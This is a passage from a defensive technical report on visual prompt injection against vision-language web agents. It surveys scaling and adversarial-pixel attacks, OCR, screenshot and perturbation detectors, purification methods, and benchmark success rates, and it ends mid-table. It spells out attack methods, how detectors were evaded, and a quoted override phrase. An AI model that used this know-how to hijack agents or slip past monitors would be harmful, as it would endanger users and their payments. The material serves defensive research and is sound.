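The danger also depends on how much the image is shrunk. For *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) made 300 pictures of textures, such as foliage and woven cloth, containing words that a model was meant to read only in a reduced copy. They counted a success when a model reported the words in the reduced copy but not in the 512-pixel-wide original. The table gives the average success rate for four commercial models.

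| Width after shrinking | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

An agent could hardly use a screenshot 64 pixels wide, so this kind of picture mainly threatens systems that work from thumbnails. Agents that read the words also took few harmful actions. In a test with web agents, Gemini 3 Flash took an action related to the attack in 4.00% of cases, compared with 2.33% for a baseline set of images. The rates for GPT-4o were 3.67% and 1.67%.

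These results don't set an upper limit on the success of the Trail of Bits attack, which changes pixels to suit a specific resizing program. *Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates of 87 to 91% for an attack that revises its images in response to the model's answers.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence called ScaleGuard. It reads the original image and nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three resizing methods, and rejects the image if words missing from the original keep appearing in the copies. On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard reduced the attacks' success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. General clean-up, such as blurring or compressing the image, made almost no difference in a similar test.

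ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 clean images, but a detector that wrongly rejected 4% of clean images would still have about a one in 17 chance of passing all 70. ScaleGuard must also read ten versions of every image, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long that takes.

### OCR followed by a text detector

The most direct way to check an image for hostile instructions is to extract its text with OCR and pass it to a text detector such as Prompt Guard 2 or PromptArmor.

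Extracting text from an image and checking that text with a detector fails if either step fails. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-OCR to extract words from the attack images in WAInjectBench, then gave the words to several text detectors. PromptArmor caught more than three quarters of the attacks from *VPI-Bench* (Cao and colleagues). It caught 39% of attacks that used hidden page elements, 38% of those in forum posts and similar material, and none of the simple pop-ups. Prompt Guard 2 caught 55% of the attacks that used hidden page elements and no attacks of the other seven kinds.

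Some of those images contained altered pixels but no words, so OCR had no text to find. The pop-ups did contain words, but a detector trained on phrases like "ignore your earlier instructions" won't flag "click here to continue", even if OCR reads it perfectly.

OCR can also be slow. DeepSeek-OCR took an average of 78.69 seconds per screenshot in these tests. Tesseract, a much lighter open-source program, took under two seconds, including an extra step to make faint text clearer.

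What the harness does with the picture afterwards matters as much as the OCR. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested three defences in which a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the words and the harness sent them to the agent's model along with the original picture:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Extracted text with detected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
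| The same, plus a warning not to follow instructions found only in the picture | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The figures are attack success rates, and the attackers didn't revise their images to overcome the defences. Removing the injection from the extracted text gave limited protection, probably because the model could still read it in the picture. An inspector that finds an injection should therefore withhold the picture too. For a typed invoice, the harness could send only the inspected text, although the agent would lose information from the layout.

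OCR also can't detect an instruction that has no words. Researchers at NVIDIA showed that an attacker can convey a command through a picture puzzle or a row of emoji-like symbols, which a model may still interpret.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can inspect the picture directly and, like PromptArmor, use the user's request as context.

Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, tested six models as inspectors. They gave each model the user's instruction and a screenshot of a real web page with a short passage added. The model had to decide whether any text on the page would draw the agent away from the instruction, and mark the passage responsible. Lee and Choi told the models that ordinary interface text, such as "Add to cart", isn't an attack in itself, and instructed them to analyse the page before deciding.

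The added text conflicted with the user's instruction in 62% of the 9,954 test cases. In the rest, it was written in a similar style but either fitted the instruction or had nothing to do with it. A model therefore couldn't succeed just by flagging anything that looked like an added notice.

| Model | Attacks flagged | Harmless pages flagged | Attacks flagged and correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|
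| GPT-5.6-luna | 73% | 11% | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% | 13% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% | 18% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 42% | 18% | 20% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 48% | 2% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 40% | 12% | 5% |

Llama-4-Scout flagged 40% of the attacks but marked the right place in only 5%. If the invoice company used it, a reviewer might open an alert, find a box around a harmless photograph and dismiss a real attack. But Llama-4-Scout usually quoted the right words, so the reviewer should see the quotation as well as the box.

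A second request to the same model can catch some misplaced boxes. The inspector draws the box on the screenshot and asks the model to copy out the words inside it, without giving it the expected words. If the copy doesn't match the earlier quotation, the inspector searches for the quoted words again. Lee and Choi first tried asking whether the quoted text was inside the box, but the models answered yes too often.

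They also replaced each hostile passage with one that fitted the user's instruction, in the same position and style. GPT-5.6-luna changed its verdict to harmless in 80% of the cases where it had caught the original attack. Gemma-3-27B did so in only 23%, which suggests that it was often reacting to something other than a conflict with the instruction.

The false-positive rates could be lower on ordinary pages, because every harmless page in the test contained an added passage. Other models generated both the passages and their labels, and people checked only some of them, so a few of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the test.

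### A classifier trained on screenshots

A company can also train a small model to recognise attacked screenshots. Chen and colleagues trained the screenshot version of BrowseSafe-Guard this way, starting from a vision-language model with 0.8 billion parameters. It looks at the whole screenshot and, like the text version, learns from attacked and clean copies of the same page.

The screenshot detector achieved an F1 score of 0.933 with a false-positive rate of 6.08%. F1 combines precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, with the true-positive rate:

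F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

The test had equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, so this score corresponds to catching about 93% of the attacks.

Chen and colleagues kept a page only if Claude Sonnet 5 confirmed that the screenshot contained the injection. If an injection failed this check, they moved it elsewhere on the page. The result is therefore weak evidence about text too faint for Claude Sonnet 5 to find.

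A detector's accuracy depends heavily on its training data. A fine-tuned version of LLaVA-1.5 that Du and colleagues tested caught only 13% of attacks, despite being nearly nine times the size of BrowseSafe-Guard. Its harmless training examples were ordinary photographs and its attacks came from a different collection, so it had little chance to learn the difference between a normal web page and an attacked one. A company with many scanned invoices should include them in the training data.

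### SnapGuard: smoothness and faint words

SnapGuard, published in April 2026, measures how much sharpness varies across a screenshot and separately searches for words that might prompt an agent to act. It does this without large models.

The first measure uses gradients. A gradient describes how quickly brightness changes around a pixel, so it is large at the edge of a black letter and zero in a blank area. SnapGuard converts the screenshot to greyscale, calculates the size of the gradient at each pixel, and takes the variance:

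φ = average of (gradient size)² − (average gradient size)²

This four-by-four patch has one black pixel on a white background. For simplicity, the gradient here compares each pixel with the one to its right and the one below, so pixels in the last row and column have no gradient value.

```
Brightness             Gradient size

255 255 255 255          0  255    0
255   0 255 255        255  361    0
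255 255 255 255          0    0    0
255 255 255 255
```

The black pixel differs by 255 from both neighbours, which gives a size of √(255² + 255²) = 361. The average of the nine squared sizes is 28,900, and the average size is 96.7. The variance is therefore 28,900 − 96.7², or about 19,500. It would be only 120 if the pixel were pale grey, with a brightness of 235, and zero if the whole patch were white.

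Du and colleagues argue that hostile content tends to make a screenshot smoother, so a low score is suspicious. Their two harmless examples scored 17,360 and 16,822, and their two attacks scored 457 and 2,672. They set the threshold at 4,450 so that no more than 5% of the harmless screenshots they measured fell below it.

SnapGuard's other branch makes faint text easier for OCR to read. It inverts every pixel with a brightness above 240, so white becomes black, and leaves the rest unchanged. Pale grey letters with a brightness of 225 differ by only 30 from a white background of 255. After inversion, the background is 0 and the letters are still 225. SnapGuard runs OCR on both versions and combines the words. On one government form, OCR found only the form's normal text in the original version, but also found instructions to override the user's task in the inverted one.

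The method then checks the words against a list of patterns for requests to click something, follow a link, enter a password or override earlier instructions. Without the inversion step, the share of attacks caught fell from 66% to 57%. Without the gradient measure, it fell to 49%, but the average false-positive rate also fell, from 9% to 5%.

Du and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.75 for SnapGuard, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o with a detection prompt. SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image and GPT-4o took 14.50. The overall scores conceal a large difference between the kinds of attack:

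| | SnapGuard | Prompted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of attack that use words, average caught | 77% | 88% |
| Three kinds that use altered pixels, average caught | 47% | 1% |
| Harmless embedded images flagged | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless screenshots flagged | 14% | 0% |

SnapGuard's higher F1 score comes from its results on attacks that contain no words. When the instructions were written in an image, GPT-4o caught more attacks than SnapGuard and raised no false alarms, though it took eight times as long. If the invoice agent viewed 200 harmless screenshots a day, a false-positive rate of 14% would produce 28 unnecessary alerts.

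Plain white pages could cause some of those alerts. Suppose a share *p* of a page's pixels are on sharp edges with a gradient of 255, and the rest are blank. The variance is then 255² × *p* × (1 − *p*). A busy page with edges on 20% of its pixels would score about 10,400, while a sparse page with edges on 5% would score about 3,100, below SnapGuard's threshold. The exact scores depend on how the software calculates gradients, but mostly blank pages will score low under any method.

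Du and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform screenshot gets a low score, but they don't break down the false alarms by the amount of white space. Some may have come from harmless phrases like "click here" instead. The measure can also miss hostile instructions, because it covers the whole screenshot and a short line of text barely changes the score of a busy page.

Invoices, login forms and search pages are mostly white, so the invoice company shouldn't adopt the published threshold without checking it. It could score a few hundred of its own harmless screenshots and scanned invoices, and set a separate threshold for each type. If the harmless invoices score as low as the attacks, no threshold will separate them, and the company should skip the gradient measure for invoices and rely on reading the words.

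## Detecting images altered by adversarial optimisation

An attacker can also steer a model with a picture that contains no hostile words. The picture looks like an ordinary product photo, scan or wallpaper, but it contains an adversarial perturbation, a pattern of tiny pixel changes that makes a particular model respond the way the attacker wants.

### How tiny changes add up

Let *x* be the original picture, δ the changes to its pixel values, *M* the model and *y* the output the attacker wants, such as a click on a certain button. The attacker's problem is to find the δ that does the following:

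minimise ℓ(y, M(x + δ, request)), while changing no pixel value by more than ε

The loss ℓ is small when the model is likely to produce *y*, and the limit ε keeps the changes hard to see. An attacker rarely knows exactly what the user will ask or what else will be on the screen, so the search can minimise the average loss over many plausible requests and screens.

A much simpler model shows why small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a model scores a picture by multiplying each of its 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. The attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 2 brightness levels out of 255 and lowers every other pixel by 2. The score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 200. Raising or lowering each pixel by 2 at random typically moves the score by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 2, because most of the effects cancel out. A person would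 probably not notice either change.

An attacker needs the target model's weights to calculate how best to change each pixel. Without them, the attacker can prepare the image on another model and hope it also works on the target, but this method, called transfer, is much less reliable.

OCR doesn't detect adversarial changes to an image because it recognises the shapes of characters, and these changes don't form letters. Any words the attack involves first appear in a model's output. Comparing a PDF's text with the words on its page image won't help either, because the two will match.

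### Altered patches on a computer screen

*Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on agents that control a Windows computer. The agents used open-weight Llama 3.2 Vision models, and the attacker knew the weights. The attacker could alter only part of the screen, either a square in the middle of the wallpaper or the picture in a social media post. One set of patches was meant to make the agent fill the computer's memory, and another to make it open a website the attacker chose. An attack counted as successful only if the agent produced the attacker's commands exactly.

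A patch made for one request and one screen worked every time with that combination. With a different request on the same screen, it worked in 57 to 100% of cases when the model's output had no randomness. It never worked on a different screen.

The researchers then made patches using 12 requests and 12 screens, which generalised far better. The table gives success rates for requests and screens that played no part in making the patches, again without randomness:

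| Other differences from the conditions used to make the patch | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Different screen parser (the program that labels buttons and text for the agent) | 40–98% |
| Agent already several steps into its task | 42–67% |

With the most randomness tested, the first figure fell to between 75 and 90%. A patch made for three Llama models at once worked on all of them at least 90% of the time, but it failed on a fourth model from the same family.

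These tests made the attack somewhat easier, because no icons covered the patch on the desktop and the altered post was always first in the social media feed. Both this paper and its NeurIPS conference version, *MIP against Agent*, warn that a patch could also make an agent send out the user's private data.

### WebInject: altering a whole page

In *WebInject*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) assumed a more powerful attacker, who owns the website or has broken into it. The attacker adds code that slightly changes the colours the browser displays, so that an agent working from a screenshot clicks a point the attacker has chosen.

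The attacker knew the model's weights in these tests too. The five models were UI-TARS, Phi-4, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, all open-weight and fairly small. The attack succeeded 96 to 98% of the time, compared with at most 35% for pop-ups with written instructions. Rewording the user's request made little difference. In one test with Gemma 3, it reduced the success rate from 98.8% to 95.7%.

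Earlier attacks of this kind failed completely under the same conditions. They had altered the screenshot, which a website owner can't do. When the researchers put the same kind of alteration into the page, the monitor's colour settings changed the pixel values enough to ruin it. WebInject works because its search accounts for those settings. Ordinary image processing can therefore destroy a perturbation, unless the attacker accounts for that processing.

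A page that uses WebInject has to contain code that redraws the page's pixels, and this code doesn't appear in a screenshot. Wang and colleagues suggest checking the page's source for it. They also point out that detectors like DataSentinel don't apply, since the attack injects no text.

### VWA-Adv: putting words in a caption

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks by an ordinary seller or forum member who can alter one picture that covers less than 5% of the page. Its benchmark, VWA-Adv, has 200 attack tasks on a shopping site, a classified adverts site and a forum. In some tasks the attacker tries to mislead the agent about details such as price or colour, and in others to make it add an item to the basket or leave a review.

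When an agent uses a separate model to caption pictures, that model is often open-weight, so an attacker can optimise a picture against it even when the agent's main model is secret. Wu and colleagues compared three versions of an agent that ran on GPT-4o:

| Source of captions | How the attacker prepared the picture | Captions with the attacker's message | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
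| Open-weight captioner | Using the captioner's weights | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o itself | On other, public models | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | On other, public models | Not applicable | 10% |

With the older GPT-4V, the attack on the captioner succeeded 67% of the time.

Adding the captioner raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 10% to 31%. A company that has checked only its agent's main model could miss this risk, so it should list every model that processes images, including captioners and screen parsers.

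The attack turns the picture into text that a text detector can inspect, but the caption may contain only a false description. Liu and colleagues collected 298 pictures altered by this attack for their benchmark, and 94 of them produced captions with an explicit instruction.

Asking another model to check the agent's work can also backfire. Wu and colleagues added a checker that reviewed what the agent had done and could make it try again. The attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25% when the checker received accurate captions, but rose to 36% when it received the false ones, partly because the checker rejected some correct work and told the agent to do what the attacker wanted.

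### One altered product photo in 2026

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported much higher success rates with a similarly limited attacker. The attacker controlled one small picture, such as a product photo or a tutor's portrait, and knew the model's weights and how the agent's software worked. The attacker didn't know the user's exact request or where on the page the picture would appear.

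The researchers used six open-weight models and 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test shop. They swapped the picture inside their own browser, so the real sites never received it. They kept only tasks in which, without the attack, the agent succeeded and chose something other than the attacker's item. With the altered picture, the agent clicked the attacker's item 91.9% of the time on average. One agent ran its tasks to the end and completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9% of them.

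Older attacks did badly in the same tests. The VWA-Adv method caused the intended click in only 9 to 16% of cases, partly because it is designed to change a description of the picture, not the click itself. Even the new attack's success rate fell to about 74% on home-services sites, where the photos are small. Wu and colleagues also found that attacks worked less well with small pictures. Attacks that are better hidden also succeed less often. Halving the permitted change to each pixel reduced success on shopping sites from 94% to 73%.

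### What happens when the weights are secret

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested closed models, and the closed models that Wu and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. The evidence on current closed models is therefore indirect and comes mostly from transfer between open-weight models.

Han and colleagues found that an altered picture is much more likely to work on models closely related to the one it was made for. Such pictures worked 81 to 94% of the time on newer versions and other close relatives, but only 4.5 to 24% of the time on models from a different family. A company that fine-tunes a public model, or keeps its exact version secret, should assume that pictures made for the public version may still work.

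This seems to conflict with the patch that failed on a fourth Llama model. The results probably differ because the Llama patch had to produce a 33-token program exactly, whereas Han and colleagues needed only a short command to click the right item.

A closed model from an unrelated family is harder to attack, but the 10% success rate against GPT-4o still matters because anyone can email the invoice agent as often as they like. If each altered invoice had an independent 10% chance of working, there would be a 65% chance that at least one in ten worked. The real chance is probably lower, since a model that resists one altered invoice may well resist the next. Newer closed models may also be more resistant, but that needs testing.

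### Comparing answers to altered copies

One way to detect an adversarial perturbation is to crop or blur the image and compare the model's answers before and after. A perturbation depends on a precise pattern of pixel values, so these edits may break it and change the answer. The answer to an ordinary photo should stay much the same.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, turned this idea into a detector:

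1. It makes several altered copies of the picture, for example by rotating it, blurring it or covering part of it.
2. It sends each copy to the model and collects the answers.
3. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the similarity of every pair of answers. Identical answers have a similarity of 1.
4. It divides each answer's row of similarities by the row's total, so that the row adds up to 1.
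5. It calculates how much each pair of rows differs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
6. It flags the picture if the largest divergence is at or above a threshold, which is 0.025 for images. It also flags the picture if the model refuses to answer every copy.

Suppose the invoice company uses this method on a photographed delivery note, with three copies. Two of the alterations break the perturbation, so the model describes a delivery note. The third leaves it intact, and the model answers with a demand to change a bank account. The similarities might be:

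| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Answer 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Answer 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The first row adds up to 2.35, so dividing by the total gives 0.426, 0.404 and 0.170. The third row becomes 0.222, 0.222 and 0.556. The divergence of the third row from the first is:

0.222 × ln(0.222 / 0.426) + 0.222 × ln(0.222 / 0.404) + 0.556 × ln(0.556 / 0.170) = 0.38

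This divergence is far above the threshold of 0.025, so JailGuard flags the picture. If every pair of answers had a similarity of 0.95, the largest divergence would be 0.0009 and the picture would pass. If only the third answer then changed, JailGuard would flag the picture once that answer's similarity to the other two fell to about 0.78.

The method can fail if the alterations disrupt the perturbation in all three copies. The model then gives three harmless answers that agree, so the picture passes and the agent receives the original with its perturbation intact. Including an unaltered copy in the comparison would reduce this risk.

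JailGuard classified 82.9% of images correctly in its developers' tests, which used the chat model MiniGPT-4. Many of the attacks in those tests were jailbreaks, which try to make a model produce forbidden content. Liu and colleagues tested JailGuard on images designed to attack web agents, and it caught only 5% of WebInject's screenshots and 13% of VWA-Adv's product photos. They also used MiniGPT-4, asking it to describe each image, but the attackers had optimised the images against other models. The attackers' perturbations may have had no effect on MiniGPT-4, in which case its answers would have agreed whether or not the image was hostile.

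To adapt the method to an agent, the detector should use the agent's own model and the user's real request, and compare the actions the model proposes for each copy. Rotating or flipping a screenshot would move the buttons and change the correct action, so only mild alterations are suitable. Zhang and colleagues advise adjusting JailGuard's settings for the model it protects. They used eight copies by default and found that four worked nearly as well, but even four would add four model calls for every screenshot.

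### Classifiers trained on image embeddings

An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. A simple classifier can learn to separate the embeddings of altered pictures from those of normal ones. This is fast and takes little compute, because the encoder is small and each picture goes through it only once.

Liu and colleagues built a classifier to detect attack images using CLIP, a widely used encoder, and trained it on 1,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 attack images from JailGuard's collection. It detected about 2% of WebInject's screenshots. Training it on an attack against web agents helped it detect that attack, but it usually did poorly on others. After training on VWA-Adv screenshots, it also flagged a fifth of the harmless screenshots.

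The method has two likely weaknesses. An encoder captures what a picture shows, so it may discard the faint pattern that a detector needs. Attackers can also download the same encoder. When Wu and colleagues attacked GPT-4o without access to its weights, they optimised their pictures against four versions of CLIP, including the one in this classifier.

### Statistical tests on pixels and internal activity

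Other detectors test whether a picture's pixels have unusual statistics. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) detects perturbations by adapting methods for finding messages hidden in photos. In SnapGuard, Du and colleagues also test pixels, using a gradient measure.

Screenshots are difficult for these tests because one page can contain sharp text, compressed photographs and flat blocks of colour, each with different normal statistics. Testing each picture separately before the browser combines them may work better, but it would miss an attack like WebInject, which alters the page as a whole.

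A test can also examine the model's internal activity while it processes the picture. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) proposes such a detector for jailbreaks. Because these detectors need access to the model's internals, a company can use one on an open-weight model it runs itself, but not on a closed model it reaches through an API. Open-weight models are also the most exposed to these attacks.

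### Ten detectors that failed

Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers for years before AI agents existed. Several groups announced detectors that seemed to recognise altered images reliably, but Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of them and evaded them all.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against attacks designed without regard to the detector. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks for each detector. An attacker can search for a perturbation that both causes an error in the main model and keeps the detector's score low. They concluded that altered images need not have the features people had taken as signs of alteration, and that an attacker could avoid those features.

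The 2018 steganalysis paper argues that its detector is safer because it isn't a neural network, so an attacker can't directly reuse the method that fooled the main model. That would make an attack less convenient, but other methods might still work. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that a stronger attack in 2018 also defeated feature squeezing, which compares a model's answer for a picture with its answer for a simplified copy. JailGuard is based on a similar comparison.

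The 2019 review draws practical advice from Carlini and Wagner's work, and much of it still applies to a company choosing a product. Randomness in a detector can force the attacker to make larger changes to the image. Defences that work directly on raw pixel values have done badly, so SnapGuard's gradient measure warrants caution. Developers should report false positives as well as detections, and test against strong attacks on more than one set of images. A high detection rate on old attack images is weak evidence of how well a detector would work against an attacker who has a copy of it.

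### Cleaning the picture instead

The harness can also try to remove a perturbation by compressing, blurring or adding noise to every picture, an approach known as purification. It doesn't need to decide which pictures are hostile. Han and colleagues measured its effect on their attack and on the agents' normal work:

| Cleaning method | Success on normal tasks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
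| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Moderate noise | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Strong noise | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Success on normal tasks without cleaning is 100% because the researchers had kept only tasks that the agents could complete. The slight blur did not lower this rate but stopped few attacks. Strong noise halved the attack's success rate but made the agents fail more than 40% of their normal tasks.

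The attacker hadn't optimised the images to survive any of this cleaning. An attacker who expected JPEG compression could include it in the optimisation, as WebInject does with monitor colours, so purification would probably be less effective against a determined attacker than it was in these tests.

Cleaning could also cause errors for the invoice agent. Blur or compression may make an 8 look like a 3 in an account number in small print. The harness could avoid this by reading the numbers from the original image with OCR and sending the cleaned image to the model only for layout.

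Purification produces no alert. If it stops an attack, nobody learns that a supplier's website is hostile, and the attacker can keep trying. The harness can get a warning by running the model on both the original and the cleaned picture and comparing the proposed actions. If the model proposes paying a different account for each picture, a person should look at the invoice. This comparison needs only one extra model call, but it has the same weakness as feature squeezing.

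### Checks elsewhere in the agent

Some defences look for contradictions between descriptions of an image, without altering its pixels. Wu and colleagues had the agent's main model caption each picture separately, and replaced the captioner's original caption if the two disagreed. This reduced the success of attacks on the captioner almost to zero. But the check required many extra model calls, because 70% of the pages in their tests had more than ten pictures. An attacker could also target the main model's captions, 38% of which had carried the attacker's message in the earlier test.

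Han and colleagues tried a similar caption check against their own attack, and its success rate fell only from 91.9% to 90.5%. The attack can work without changing an image's caption because it targets the model's choice between items. WebSentinel, a detector for injected text, reduced the success rate to 86.5%.

Aichberger and colleagues suggest a verifier that receives the user's request and the agent's proposed actions but not the screen, so that a hostile image can't influence it. The idea is untested against their patches. It should work best when the attacker's goal is plainly unrelated to the task, such as opening a strange website. It would have more trouble when the user asks for a carpet and the agent buys the attacker's carpet. WebGuard, which assesses the risk of each action before the agent carries it out, made no difference to the attack by Han and colleagues.

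The agents in their tests refer to each item on a page by a short label, such as "A", and the perturbation makes the model choose the attacker's label. The most effective defence they tested was to replace these labels with random six-character codes at every step, which cut the attack's success rate on shopping sites from 93.8% to 11.7%. It was also the least practical, because the models could hardly use the codes and their success on normal tasks fell from 100% to 15.9%. Training a model to handle random codes might solve this, but nobody yet knows whether the defence would still work after that training.

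### When this control is worth its cost

The methods differ in what they require and in how closely their tests resemble an agent at work:

| Method | Tested on | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | A chat model; also single images from attacks on web agents, by Liu and colleagues | Several extra model calls per image |
| Embedding classifier | Single images from attacks on web agents | Examples of altered images |
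| Test of internal activity | Vision-language models, for jailbreaks | A model the company runs itself |
| SnapGuard | Single images from attacks on web agents | A threshold suited to the company's own pages |
| Purification | Working web agents, by Han and colleagues | Tolerance for lost detail |
| Separate captions | Working web agents, by Wu and colleagues and Han and colleagues | An extra model call per picture |

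None of these methods is reliable enough to use alone. A company should consider one if the agent uses a model that is open-weight or closely related to an open-weight model, strangers can supply images, and a wrong action would do serious harm. If the agent uses only closed models, the company should deal with hostile written instructions first, because they are easier to produce and account for the attacks that security companies have described on real websites.

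Some changes to an agent's setup cost less than a detector. A company can remove an open-weight captioner that its agent doesn't need. The harness can block adverts, and leave out strangers' photos when the task doesn't depend on them. For example, an agent checking a supplier's delivery terms doesn't need the pictures in customer reviews.

The invoice agent can't leave out pictures altogether, because some invoices arrive as scans or photographs. If it runs on an open-weight model, it meets all three conditions. Checking eight copies of every screenshot would add 1,600 model calls on a day with 200 screenshots. If the agent instead checked only the pictures that could lead to a payment or a change of bank details, ten scanned invoices a day would take 80 calls.

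Even then, the company should expect the detector to miss altered invoices, particularly if the attacker has prepared for the detector. The payment step needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the image, such as comparing the account number with a supplier record that the agent can't edit.

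## How accurate detectors are and what their false alarms cost

In published tests, injection detectors catch anywhere from almost none of the attacks to all of them, depending on the attack, the form in which the detector receives it, and how many harmless inputs the detector also flags. Results on two benchmarks built for web agents, WAInjectBench and BrowseSafe++, cover most of this range.

### WAInjectBench: twelve detectors and six attacks

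Liu and colleagues tested six text detectors and six image detectors. Two of the six attacks alter pixels: VWA-Adv changes product photos, and WebInject changes whole pages. The other four mostly use words:

- Pop-up adds a false dialog box.
- WASP puts instructions in forum posts and software issue reports.
- EIA adds a faint form field that asks for personal information.
- VPI, from VPI-Bench, uses pop-ups, emails and chat messages.

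The researchers collected 991 attack texts and 2,022 attack images. They added 2,707 harmless texts and 948 harmless images of the same kinds, such as comments, emails, captions, product photos and screenshots. A detector therefore couldn't score well just by telling an email from a caption.

The table shows the percentage of attack screenshots that each image detector flagged. The last two columns also include individual product photos.

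| Image detector | EIA | Pop-up | WASP | VPI | WebInject | VWA-Adv | All attack images | Harmless images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 78 | 75 | 93 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 38.1 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned | 30 | 58 | 57 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 20.8 | 9.3 |
| JailGuard | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| CLIP classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, prompted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
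| Flag if any detector does | 84 | 85 | 100 | 95 | 13 | 12 | 49.8 | 13.8 |

GPT-4o was clearly the best single detector. It caught 75 to 94% of the screenshots with visible injections and flagged only 2 of 722 harmless screenshots, but it missed every WebInject page. JailGuard, which looks for altered pixels by comparing a model's answers to several copies of an image, flagged attacks only slightly more often than harmless images.

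The averages depend on the mix of attacks. Just over half of the attack images contained altered pixels, which GPT-4o almost always missed. It caught 81% of the other 941 images.

Text detectors did well when an injection gave an explicit instruction in ordinary page text, and failed when it didn't:

| Text detector | EIA | VPI web text | WASP | VPI emails and messages | VWA-Adv captions | Pop-up | No explicit instruction | Harmless text |
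|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 92 | 96 | 61 | 55 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| DataSentinel | 98 | 86 | 0 | 39 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0.5 | 0–8 | 0.4 |
| Flag if any detector does | 100 | 98 | 61 | 71 | 40 | 1 | 0–8 | 1.7 |

The other two text detectors, known-answer detection and a classifier trained on text embeddings, caught nothing. The "no explicit instruction" column covers 390 texts, such as a caption that gives a false price or a label that presents the attacker's form field as the right place for an address.

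How easy an attack is to detect can depend heavily on whether the detector checks text or screenshots. Text detectors caught about 1% of the pop-ups, whose text was little more than a request to click a numbered button, while GPT-4o caught 75% of them in screenshots. EIA was easier to catch as text because its form field was designed to blend into the page.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether different thresholds would help four of the weaker detectors. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. The four detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, the best of them caught 6.3% of attacks.

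### Newer models on four of the same attacks

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results say little about what a current model can detect. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, tested newer models on versions of the four attacks that use words:

| Attack | GPT-4o, in WAInjectBench | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Pop-up | 75% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| WASP | 93% | 100% | 100% |
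| VPI | 94% | 85% | 95% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable because the tests differ. Cao and colleagues designed their test for detectors that receive the page's HTML and the user's request as well as the screenshot, and this extra information may account for some of the improvement.

The newer models also raised false alarms. The reported precision and detection rates imply that GPT-5.4 flagged about 5% of the harmless samples in the researchers' own test set, and Sonnet 4.6 about 17%. That set is harder than ordinary browsing because many of its harmless pages contain an added notice that resembles an injection.

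### BrowseSafe++: real injections on paired pages

Chen and colleagues at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, built BrowseSafe++, a collection of 38,675 attacked pages and clean copies. Of the injections, 32,187 came from live websites between September 2025 and September 2026, and the rest came from an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe. Every page exists as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

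The researchers used 29,500 pairs to train their own detectors, called BrowseSafe-Guard, and kept 9,175 for testing. They also gave sixteen other models one text view of each test page at a time, without the user's request. Fifteen were general-purpose models working from a written detection policy. The table shows the F1 score (which combines precision and the true-positive rate), then the false-positive rate.

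| Model | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
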